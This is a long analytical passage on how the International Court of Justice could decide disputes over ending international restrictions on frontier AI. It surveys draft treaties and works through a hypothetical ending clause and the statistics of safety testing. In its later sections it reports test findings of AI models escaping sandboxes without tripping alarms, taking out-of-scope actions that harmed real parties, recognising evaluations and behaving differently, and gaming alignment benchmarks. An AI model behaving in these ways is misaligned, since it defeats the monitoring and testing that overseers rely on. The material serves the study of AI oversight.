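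In principle, the Court gives most weight to findings from a process like its own. It called the trial findings of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia "highly persuasive", and in the Congo case it relied on a Ugandan judicial inquiry under a retired British judge. But it also gave "considerable authority" to a UN report on the Srebrenica massacre, prepared without cross-examination, because its writers were independent and had drawn carefully on comprehensive sources. Becker objects that such qualities do not guarantee a sound method. Two reports can also seem to confirm each other when both rely on the same sources.

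Becker's examples show why the participation of the states concerned matters, though he does not list it as a separate factor. A UN commission had to investigate torture in Syria without access to the country. In 2024 Israel complained that UN bodies had reported on Gaza without information that Israel held, and the Court relied on their reports without addressing the complaint. Both cases involved urgent requests for temporary orders, for which the Court accepts evidence more readily.

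Becker's article does not cover advisory opinions, but these criteria explain why the IPCC was easy to accept as a source. Its experts did not write for this case. No lawyer cross-examines them, but they survey a large body of research, state how confident they are and submit their drafts for wide review. The participants agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science, and these participants included Saudi Arabia and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, which had more reason than most to object.

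Government approval of the summaries is probably the IPCC's greatest advantage in court. A state whose representative has accepted a sentence can hardly dismiss it later as biased. But approval also makes the IPCC somewhat less independent, because a government can press for weaker wording. Governments approve only the summaries line by line, and the Court also quoted the full reports, including the finding that developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019.

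### Agreed science is an easy case

In *‘Hope With Teeth’*, Fisher and Gordhan (2026) write that the Court "stabilized the facts" about climate change by building them into its legal reasoning. They add that the Court did not have to find facts or decide a dispute. The opinion therefore offers little evidence of how the judges would handle a real scientific disagreement.

The beef hormones case is a better guide, because the EU rejected the methods of the international committee that had assessed the hormones. A scientific body can save judges from having to decide a technical question only if the states before them accept its findings.

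Governments could give an AI panel the same kind of authority. But if its findings determined when a monopoly ended, governments would have strong reasons to fight over every line of its summary, which might then be too vague for a court to use.

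## What draft AI agreements say about ending restrictions, and how a dispute could reach a court

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would restrict frontier AI until somebody can develop it safely. No government has adopted one. The drafts describe the restrictions in some detail, but most cover ending them in a sentence or two.

Older treaties offer drafters few models for ending restrictions on AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms control and environmental regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulate how one state may leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Finke also points out that a treaty can end in practice without anyone terminating it. If a treaty caps the computing power that developers may use to train an AI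 system, raising the cap far enough effectively ends the restriction.

### A monopoly with no named judge

The idea of an exclusive AI consortium comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train AI systems above a set amount of computing power. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the calculations used in training. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger training runs outside MAGIC.

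MAGIC would begin by building provably safe systems about as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would check the proof or under what conditions anyone else could resume development. Passing the safety test would let the consortium go further, which could widen its lead without ending its monopoly.

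A month later, one of the three filled part of this gap. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that a new international agency could lift the limit if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy AI at or above human level. This specifies who would decide and by what test, but the agency would also research powerful AI systems itself, so it would be judging its own work. Under the treaty, states would only promise to negotiate the agency's creation. Until they succeeded, they would review the limit themselves at yearly meetings in Geneva.

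### A date instead of a test

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill, under which a group of democracies would found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Members would need the project's approval to train systems using more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority.

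The arrangement would be interim. States would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had been developed.

Whether AGI has arrived is an easier question than whether AI is safe. A committee could compare AI systems with human workers on cost and quality, although its members might disagree about what "essentially all" tasks means. If the committee found that AGI had arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. A state that liked the interim arrangement could extend it by up to ten years by persuading the committee that AGI had not arrived. If AGI arrived after 2040, the committee's finding would make no difference, because 2045 would come first.

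MacAskill does not explain how states would choose the committee or what would happen if they missed the deadline. The definitive arrangements would not have to end the monopoly. His model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, whose founders signed an interim agreement in 1964 and aimed to replace it by the start of 1970. The interim rules stayed in force until the replacement took effect in February 1973.

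Finke recommends a shorter deadline with the opposite default. The restrictions would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member states could not agree on them in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Requiring the states' agreement would stop the organisation from imposing a test that is too strict or too lax. But an extension would also need agreement, so a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to end.

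### A halt until the danger has passed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants to stop frontier AI development everywhere instead of entrusting it to one body. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² and restrict some research, possibly for decades.

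Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions that states might require before lifting the halt:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist on the misuse and spread of AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

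These conditions appear in the explanation that accompanies the draft, not in its articles. The articles give the agreement unlimited duration and leave any revision to an Executive Council. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could amend the agreement only by consensus. Either government could therefore keep the halt in force indefinitely.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative text, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. The treaty's council would have 15 members. Any member state could block an amendment by objecting, but a simple majority of the council could approve new computing thresholds. A few governments could therefore use the thresholds to make changes that would otherwise need every member's consent. A state that disagreed could argue that such a large change was really an amendment,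 but this treaty also names no court to settle the dispute. India and Pakistan had a similar argument about whether their disagreement over dams was technical or legal.

Some critics object that MIRI has no plan for ending the halt it proposes. Many of them prefer a slow, controlled path to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The critics argue that MIRI's research restrictions would slow the safety work needed to end the halt. They also fear that a halt lasting decades would give states more time to abandon it.

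Defenders reply that the governing body could relax the rules once researchers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. They think people will by then know much better what to require. The treaty's drafters add that governments that agree to stop the race may disagree about what should follow it, so a treaty that tried to settle both would be harder to conclude.

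The reply is convincing about the test, because nobody can write a reliable measure of safety for systems that do not yet exist. It is less convincing about procedure, because drafters could decide now who will judge the safety cases, who will bear the burden of proof and whether a state that disagrees can appeal.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which each AI system would be judged separately, so restrictions would not all end at once. A network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test AI, would set a computing threshold and audit every system above it during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to pause work on that system. An international laboratory would get no exemption, so the treaty would not give it a monopoly that would later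 have to end.

The institutes would have to be convinced that a system was safe enough, which in effect puts the burden of proof on its developer. But some institutes might be able to examine only their own country's systems in depth. Institutes elsewhere would then have to accept findings they could not check, and nobody would have the power under the proposal to settle a disagreement between, say, American and Chinese testers. Scholefield and colleagues also quote a 2024 warning from Britain's institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

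### Where the drafts send disputes

| Draft | Who could loosen the restrictions | Who would settle disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti | The member states, or a future agency | Whoever the parties to the dispute choose |
| Forethought | The member states, with a committee to decide when AGI has arrived | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | The Executive Council | The Executive Council |
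| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes, one system at a time | Not specified |
| Finke | The member states, on a new organisation's proposal | Not specified |

No draft gives a state the right to take another to court. Miotti's draft refers disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means "of the parties' choice", so either side could refuse to involve judges.

MIRI's draft has the most detailed procedure. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to adjudicate. The council can order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), include narrow cyber and military operations against facilities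 that are developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues hope a fast ruling will persuade states to wait for it before they act.

The ICJ appears only in the notes on precedent, where the drafters mention that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to refer cases to the Court where appropriate. They modelled their procedure partly on the Convention but did not copy that part.

Their timetable suits a suspected secret training run. No court could meet it. Argentina, for example, waited almost four years for its judgment in Pulp Mills. But deciding whether to end a decades-long halt is much less urgent, and a council of two governments that acts by consensus is poorly suited to settling the question when they disagree. A treaty could leave emergencies to the council and send disputes about the ending condition to judges.

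### How a state could reach the ICJ

Only states can be parties to a case at the Court, so a state that wanted the monopoly to end would have to sue one or more of the consortium's members rather than the consortium.

A 2011 case at the International Court of Justice suggests how a dispute over ending restrictions could reach a court. Greece had promised not to object if its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia, applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. It then opposed the country's entry into NATO. Greece argued that NATO had made the decision collectively, but the Court looked only at Greece's own conduct and held that Greece had broken its promise. A state could similarly argue that another government had broken an AI treaty by voting to prolong a monopoly whose ending condition had been met. However, the judgment would bind only that government, so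 the consortium's other members could continue the monopoly.

The defendant must also have consented to the Court's jurisdiction. The simplest way to ensure this is to include a clause in the treaty that lets any member bring a dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application to the Court. Given Pulp Mills, the drafters of an AI treaty would be wise to mention the condition for ending restrictions explicitly in that clause.

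Without such a clause, two states can sign a special agreement to bring an existing dispute to court. This lets them write the questions themselves, which helps if they want a ruling on one technical point. But a state that benefits from the restrictions has little reason to sign.

An advisory opinion does not require a defendant. The UN General Assembly and Security Council may ask the Court for one on any legal question. Other UN organs and the specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), need the General Assembly's authorisation and may ask only legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities.

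In 1996, the Court held by eleven votes to three that it could not answer a question from the WHO because the question fell outside the agency's work. The WHO had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The judges reasoned that the WHO could study those effects and prepare for them whether or not the weapons were lawful. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, whose questions are not limited to its own work.

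A consortium founded outside the UN could request an advisory opinion only if the General Assembly authorised it to, as the Assembly has done for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is not formally a specialised agency. The consortium's treaty should also make certifying that the condition for ending restrictions has been met part of its work, so that the Court could not refuse its request as outside the scope of that work, as it did with the WHO's. The Court would probably refuse a request from an existing body with a different job, such as the International Telecommunication Union, if it asked whether an AI monopoly could end.

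The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an opinion on the question, even if the leading AI powers objected. The opinion would not bind anyone unless the treaty made it binding. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities is a precedent for this, because it requires the UN and its members to accept the Court's opinion on a dispute between them as decisive.

Establishing the facts would be harder. The Court accepts questions that mix law and fact, but an advisory request gives it no power to make a state produce evidence. In 1923 its predecessor declined to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia. Russia had refused to take part, and the judges doubted that they could establish the disputed facts without it. The present Court has been more willing to answer requests when a state objects, usually because it had enough information from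 other sources. It might not have enough if the only useful test results belonged to a consortium that would not release them.

### Appeals from a technical council

A treaty could instead have a specialised body decide first and then allow an appeal to the ICJ. International aviation has worked this way since 1944. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, states that cannot settle a dispute about the treaty by negotiation can take it to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Council members cannot vote on their own disputes. The losing state can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the ICJ, whose decision is final.

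The ICAO council is less expert than its name suggests, because its members are 36 governments whose representatives usually know aviation well but act on their governments' instructions. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the council. The four states argued that the real dispute was over Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation body had no competence to judge. The council decided by secret ballot, without giving reasons, that it could hear the case.

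The four states appealed in July 2018, and the ICJ upheld the council's decision two years later. It reasoned that a dispute about aviation remains one even if a state raises a wider defence. The council's failure to give reasons did not matter much, since jurisdiction was a question of law that the judges could decide for themselves. But the Court added that it would be better placed to hear future appeals if the council explained its findings of law and fact.

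That advice will matter in a dispute over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands complained to the council in 2022, and in May 2025 it found that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between states. Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. If the appeal takes as long as the Qatar cases did, the court would rule in about September 2027.

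All the earlier appeals, including one by India against Pakistan in 1972, concerned the council's jurisdiction. The Russian appeal could therefore be the first to show how closely the Court will review a technical council's findings of fact. If the Court defers to those findings, an AI treaty with the same structure would in practice leave the decision to the council. If the Court decides the facts afresh, it will need its own access to evidence and expertise.

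The Chicago Convention also suspends most council decisions under appeal until the Court has ruled. If an AI treaty copied this rule, one member could prolong the monopoly for two years by appealing the council's finding that an ending condition had been met. But if the finding took effect at once, states might train dangerous systems before the Court overturned it. A treaty could limit both risks by setting a deadline for the appeal and letting the Court suspend the decision only where it saw good reason.

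### Would the United States and China accept a court?

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to these drafts, have both limited the ICJ's power to hear cases against them. In 1946 the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, but it withdrew that acceptance in 1985, after the judges agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. In 2005 it also left an agreement that let states sue over the treatment of their nationals in foreign prisons. The People's Republic of China has never accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and it usually opts out of treaty clauses that send disputes there. It also refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration case over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award.

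Both countries have accepted some tribunals, however. By joining the Chicago Convention, both accepted its system of appeals. Both have also fought many cases at the World Trade Organization, although the United States later disabled the organization's appeal court. They seem readier to accept judges when the subject is narrow and membership brings benefits they want. A clause limited to the ending condition would probably have a better chance of being accepted than one covering every dispute under an AI treaty.

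Enforcing a judgment against the United States or China would be even harder. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply. The council may recommend or order measures, but any of the five permanent members, including these two, can veto them. Nicaragua went to the council after it won its case against the United States in 1986, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

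A treaty can provide penalties that do not depend on the Security Council. Under the Chicago Convention, a state that defies a final ruling loses its votes in ICAO. An AI consortium could withhold access to its models or a share of its profits, which might work against an ordinary member but would be a weak threat against the country that hosts most of the computers. In MacAskill's draft, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. He proposes giving the leaders of every founding member a kill switch for the data centres to guard against a takeover. The switch might also enforce a judgment more effectively than any Security Council resolution.

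### If the treaty says nothing about ending

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides default rules for ending a treaty that has no ending clause. As Finke sets out, Article 54 allows the parties to end the treaty at any time if they all agree. Under Article 56, one party can leave on its own only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.

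That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can rely on it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. One likely example for an AI treaty, according to Finke, is that a country outside it gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than its members. A state might also argue that new knowledge had removed the danger on which the restrictions were based.

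Hungary made an argument about new knowledge in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 it had signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build two linked dams on the Danube, one at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and one at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended work in 1989 because of growing environmental fears and protests at home. Its scientists warned that the project could contaminate groundwater, harm wetlands and damage the wells that supplied Budapest.

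Czechoslovakia replied by building a substitute dam on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river. Slovakia took over the dispute when it became independent in 1993, and the two governments brought it to the ICJ by special agreement.

Each side filed a large body of scientific evidence, and in 1997 the judges visited the river, the first site visit in the Court's history. They asked whether Hungary had faced a grave and imminent danger in 1989 that it could avoid only by stopping work, and held that they did not need to decide whose view was "scientifically better founded". The judges accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent, but only if it was already certain to occur. They found that the dangers were still uncertain in 1989 and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such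 as adding gravel to the riverbed or treating the drinking water.

The Court considered the science more than it suggested, since it had to read the studies to conclude that the danger was uncertain. But its test made the task much easier. If a state must show that a danger is certain, serious disagreement among scientists is enough to defeat its case, and the judges need not decide which scientists are right.

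Hungary's attempt to end the treaty also failed. The treaty had no termination clause, and the judges saw no sign that either side had meant to allow withdrawal from a long-term joint investment. Hungary argued that environmental knowledge had changed fundamentally since 1977. The Court replied that advances in this knowledge were not "completely unforeseen", and that several of the treaty's articles already allowed the two states to take them into account. The Court also said that a real emergency could temporarily excuse a state from performing a treaty but could not end the treaty.

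This reasoning would make it very hard to escape an AI treaty through Article 62. The treaty's drafters would be hoping for progress in AI safety, so no state could easily call that progress unforeseen. Finke's example has the same weakness, because several drafts already plan for countries that do not join. Most drafts also include a way to revise the computing limits, and judges would probably tell a dissatisfied state to use it.

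The Court gave Hungary and Slovakia much the same answer. It held that both had broken their 1977 treaty, Hungary by stopping work and Czechoslovakia by diverting the river, but that the treaty remained in force. It told them to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant, by current standards rather than those of 1977, and to negotiate a solution. The judges said it was not for them to decide the result of those negotiations.

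New knowledge therefore gave Hungary a right to new negotiations, but not a right to leave the treaty. A right to negotiate helps when both sides want a settlement. But if a consortium is content with its monopoly, a duty to negotiate in good faith might lead to years of meetings without any change.

The two delegations in the Danube talks produced a draft agreement in early 1998, but Hungary's government did not approve it. In September 1998 Slovakia asked the Court for a further judgment. The Court had not ruled when Slovakia withdrew the request in 2017, almost 19 years later. The Gabčíkovo plant still operates, and Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros.

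## A worked example: a court is asked whether an AI monopoly may end

No existing draft contains an ending condition that judges could apply as written. The clause below is a hypothetical one that no government or researcher has proposed. Inspectors could check (a) by counting and testers could measure (b), but (c) calls for a scientific judgment.

> *Hypothetical Article 20.* The consortium's exclusive right to develop frontier AI ends when:
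>
> (a) verified monitoring covers at least 95 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips;
>
> (b) frontier systems act in seriously harmful ways in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials in the agreed tests; and
>
> (c) a reliable method exists for making such systems safe.
>
> Any member state may bring a dispute about whether these conditions hold before the International Court of Justice.

Suppose one member, the challenger, wants its own companies to build frontier AI and says that all three conditions hold. Another member, the host, has most of the consortium's data centres on its territory and disagrees. The monopoly continues if the host wins on any one condition.

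### Counting the world's AI chips

For condition (a), the court needs to know how many chips inspectors monitor and how many exist. The consortium's inspectors know the first number. The second has to come from chipmakers' sales records, customs data and visits to data centres, and it can only be an estimate because smuggled chips aren't recorded. The monitoring technology is also unfinished. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run AI project set up a team to develop it, and suggests exploring controls built into the chips.

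A small error in the total could change the result. Suppose the records list 20 million chips and inspectors monitor 19.2 million of them, or 96 per cent. If smugglers or a secret programme hold more than about 210,000 others, the true share is below 95 per cent. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. They can check the material a state declares much more easily than they can show that it has declared everything. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991.

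The judges could settle some of the dispute as a matter of law. The clause refers to chips, but a new chip may do many times the work of an old one, so the parties would probably argue about whether to count computing power instead. They might also disagree about which chips are "advanced" and whether broken ones count.

Auditors and statisticians from outside the industry could do most of the counting. Chip engineers would be harder to use, since chipmakers might gain customers if the monopoly ended. A court could therefore decide for itself whether this condition is met, using its own experts, much as the ICJ used two geographers to examine a coastline. If it reviewed a monitoring body's count instead, it would look hardest at the estimate of missing chips. The host might say that its intelligence services know of a hidden stockpile but refuse to reveal how they know, and the challenger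 could not easily prove that none exists.

### Three thousand clean tests

Condition (b) limits a rate, which testers can only estimate from a finite number of trials. Suppose they run 3,000 independent trials and see no seriously harmful action. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, each trial would have a 99.9 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that all 3,000 passed would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at about 0.1 per cent. When no trial fails, they can approximate this bound by dividing three by the number of trials.

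One failure would not necessarily defeat the challenger, but the testers would need about 4,750 trials to support the same bound, or about 6,300 with two failures. They would have to set the number of trials in advance, because testers who can keep going until the results look good will sometimes pass a system that should fail.

The clause does not say how confident the court must be. After 700 clean trials, the upper bound is about 0.1 per cent at a confidence level of 50 per cent. Judges who used the balance of probabilities might accept that, while judges who wanted something closer to the criminal standard would ask for 3,000 trials. This comparison is rough, because a confidence level is not the probability that a system is safe. That probability also depends on what the judges had reason to believe before they saw the tests.

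The trials must also be independent. If the testers ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, they would in effect have run only 30 trials. The upper bound would then be about 9.5 per cent. A court-appointed statistician could explain this without knowing anything about AI, and a lawyer could expose the problem by asking how many different scenarios the testers used.

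Judges would need more help in deciding what counts as a harmful action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a system can do. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, and counting those would cut the rate to about 16 per cent. The host would quote the higher figure, and the challenger could point out that the testers had asked the model to escape and had switched off its usual protections.

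The upper bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. In a different AISI exercise, an earlier model, Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. That 21 per cent failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary use with safeguards on, but thousands of clean tests without internet access might not have revealed the risk of such failures.

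The monopoly itself creates a further gap. While it lasts, only the consortium may build frontier systems, so the testers can examine only the consortium's systems. Ending the monopoly would free other developers to build systems nobody has tested, perhaps with different methods. The challenger could therefore satisfy condition (b) without showing anything about the systems its own companies plan to build.

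### Systems that may recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a car brakes the same whether or not an inspector is watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a statement that evaluators were reading it.

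A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's own audits for evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic's investigators linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema found almost no estimate of whether this awareness had made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

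The court would need that estimate. A system might act harmfully in 1 in 200 tasks when it detects no test, which is five times the limit in the clause, and never when it detects one. If it detected a test in 96 per cent of trials, only 120 of the 3,000 trials could reveal the problem, and it would pass all 3,000 about 55 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that a real system behaves this way, but passing every trial could not rule it out.

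Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests the situation is simulated. A court that followed this advice would weigh failures heavily against the challenger and give it only modest credit for clean runs.

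Specialists already disagree about what good results mean. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The parties in Pulp Mills also largely accepted each other's measurements but disagreed about what they meant.

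A court deciding the question afresh could appoint testers to design realistic tasks that the consortium had never seen, or to examine records of ordinary use. Either way, it would need access to the consortium's computers and logs. A court reviewing a technical body's finding could ask whether the body had estimated the effect of test awareness and why it considered the estimate good enough. This is close to the Whaling test because the judges would assess whether the method suited its purpose without redoing the science.

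### Does a reliable safety method exist?

Condition (c) is the hardest to interpret. "Such systems" could mean the frontier systems that exist on the day of the judgment or the more capable ones that follow. A method that works today might not work on a much stronger system. The judges could choose between these meanings by ordinary treaty interpretation, and their choice might decide the case.

On the evidence from late 2026, the challenger would lose under either meaning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the AISI paper behind the December findings, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Hastings-Woodhouse found little scientific consensus on how hard it is to align powerful AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI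 systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to game the tests.

The case would become difficult later, once some methods worked well and specialists disagreed about how far to trust them. A review by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how careful a court would then have to be. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

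A court that asked only whether the risk was low could therefore rule for the challenger for reasons that would no longer hold after the next large gain in capability. Condition (c) concerns the method, so the judges would have to find out why the risk was low. The consortium would hold most of the evidence, including failed experiments it had never published.

Drafters could try to avoid expert opinion by replacing condition (c) with a requirement for a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system will never take any action on a list of forbidden ones. A program called a proof checker verifies each step from the stated assumptions to the conclusion. The challenger, the host and the court could each run it and get the same answer. The judges would need hardly any technical help to decide whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

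The parties would then argue about the assumptions. Suppose the theorem covers an AI system that can act only by sending commands through a filter, and shows that no forbidden command can get past it. Even if the proof were flawless, the system could still be dangerous. It might persuade an employee to do something that the filter would have blocked, or cause harm through a series of permitted commands. A fault in a chip might make the real filter behave differently from the one in the theorem. The list of forbidden actions might also leave out some harmful ones.

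Mathematicians can tell the court exactly what a theorem assumes, which is an advantage over a vague word like "reliable". But security engineers would have to judge whether a data centre matches those assumptions, and judging whether the list covers every serious harm would partly require knowledge of people and institutions. A proof would give the court a shorter and clearer list of things to decide, but it would not establish that the assumptions were true.

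### Who could testify without a stake?

In the beef hormones case, two scientists had to judge an assessment that competed with their own work. An exclusive consortium would make such conflicts of interest much more common, because it would employ or pay most of the people with recent experience of frontier AI. The challenger's experts might have a conflict too, if they hoped to work for the companies that would enter the market.

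Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires outside evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. It also announces that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

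This criticism would apply to almost anyone with the right skills. It supports disclosing personal ties and mixing specialists from different backgrounds more than it supports excluding METR. Four rival companies took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so evaluators could compare risks across developers. A monopoly would remove both that comparison and the evaluators' other clients. Government testers such as AISI do not depend on the company for money, but they would have a stake if their own government belonged to the consortium.

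Statisticians, mathematicians and auditors would be easier to find. The court could appoint them to check the number of trials, the proof or the chip count, and use AI specialists only for questions that nobody else could answer. The judges could also openly question specialists who have conflicts of interest as witnesses, without treating them as neutral.

### Evidence the challenger may not see

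Even neutral experts can work only with the evidence they receive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Later, while gathering material for METR, it came across transcripts that the scan had missed and discovered a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, of which the company's own model, Claude, reviewed 9.2 million, found no other incident as serious.

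No court could repeat a search of that size by hand. It would have to trust the consortium's search or have its experts search the records themselves with AI tools. If the consortium alone had suitable AI systems, the experts might be using the consortium's product to check the consortium's evidence. They could at least plant known incidents among the transcripts and see how many the tool found.

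Secrecy would limit the evidence further. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

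Such secrets can affect the outcome. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the hypothetical case, the host could say that disclosure would help the challenger build the systems the treaty forbids. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than Britain had for withholding its naval orders in Corfu Channel, but the host could also use it to hide weak evidence. The ICJ can exclude the public from a hearing, but it has no established procedure for excluding one of the parties. In some British cases, the government's law officers appoint security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. An AI treaty could provide for similar lawyers with their own technical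 experts. The challenger would still have to accept a judgment based partly on evidence it had never seen, so the court should at least publish a list of what it had kept secret and why each item mattered.

### Could a scientific panel supply agreed facts?

Two international efforts already summarise AI science for governments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries have nominated experts to advise its writers. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report once a year.

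Either body could give judges reliable background, for example on why test results may not predict how a system behaves in ordinary use. The court would then have less need for a private briefing like the one it received on climate science. But both bodies summarise research and do not routinely inspect AI systems, so neither could tell the court whether the consortium's newest system had passed condition (b) unless the treaty gave that body the access and staff to check.

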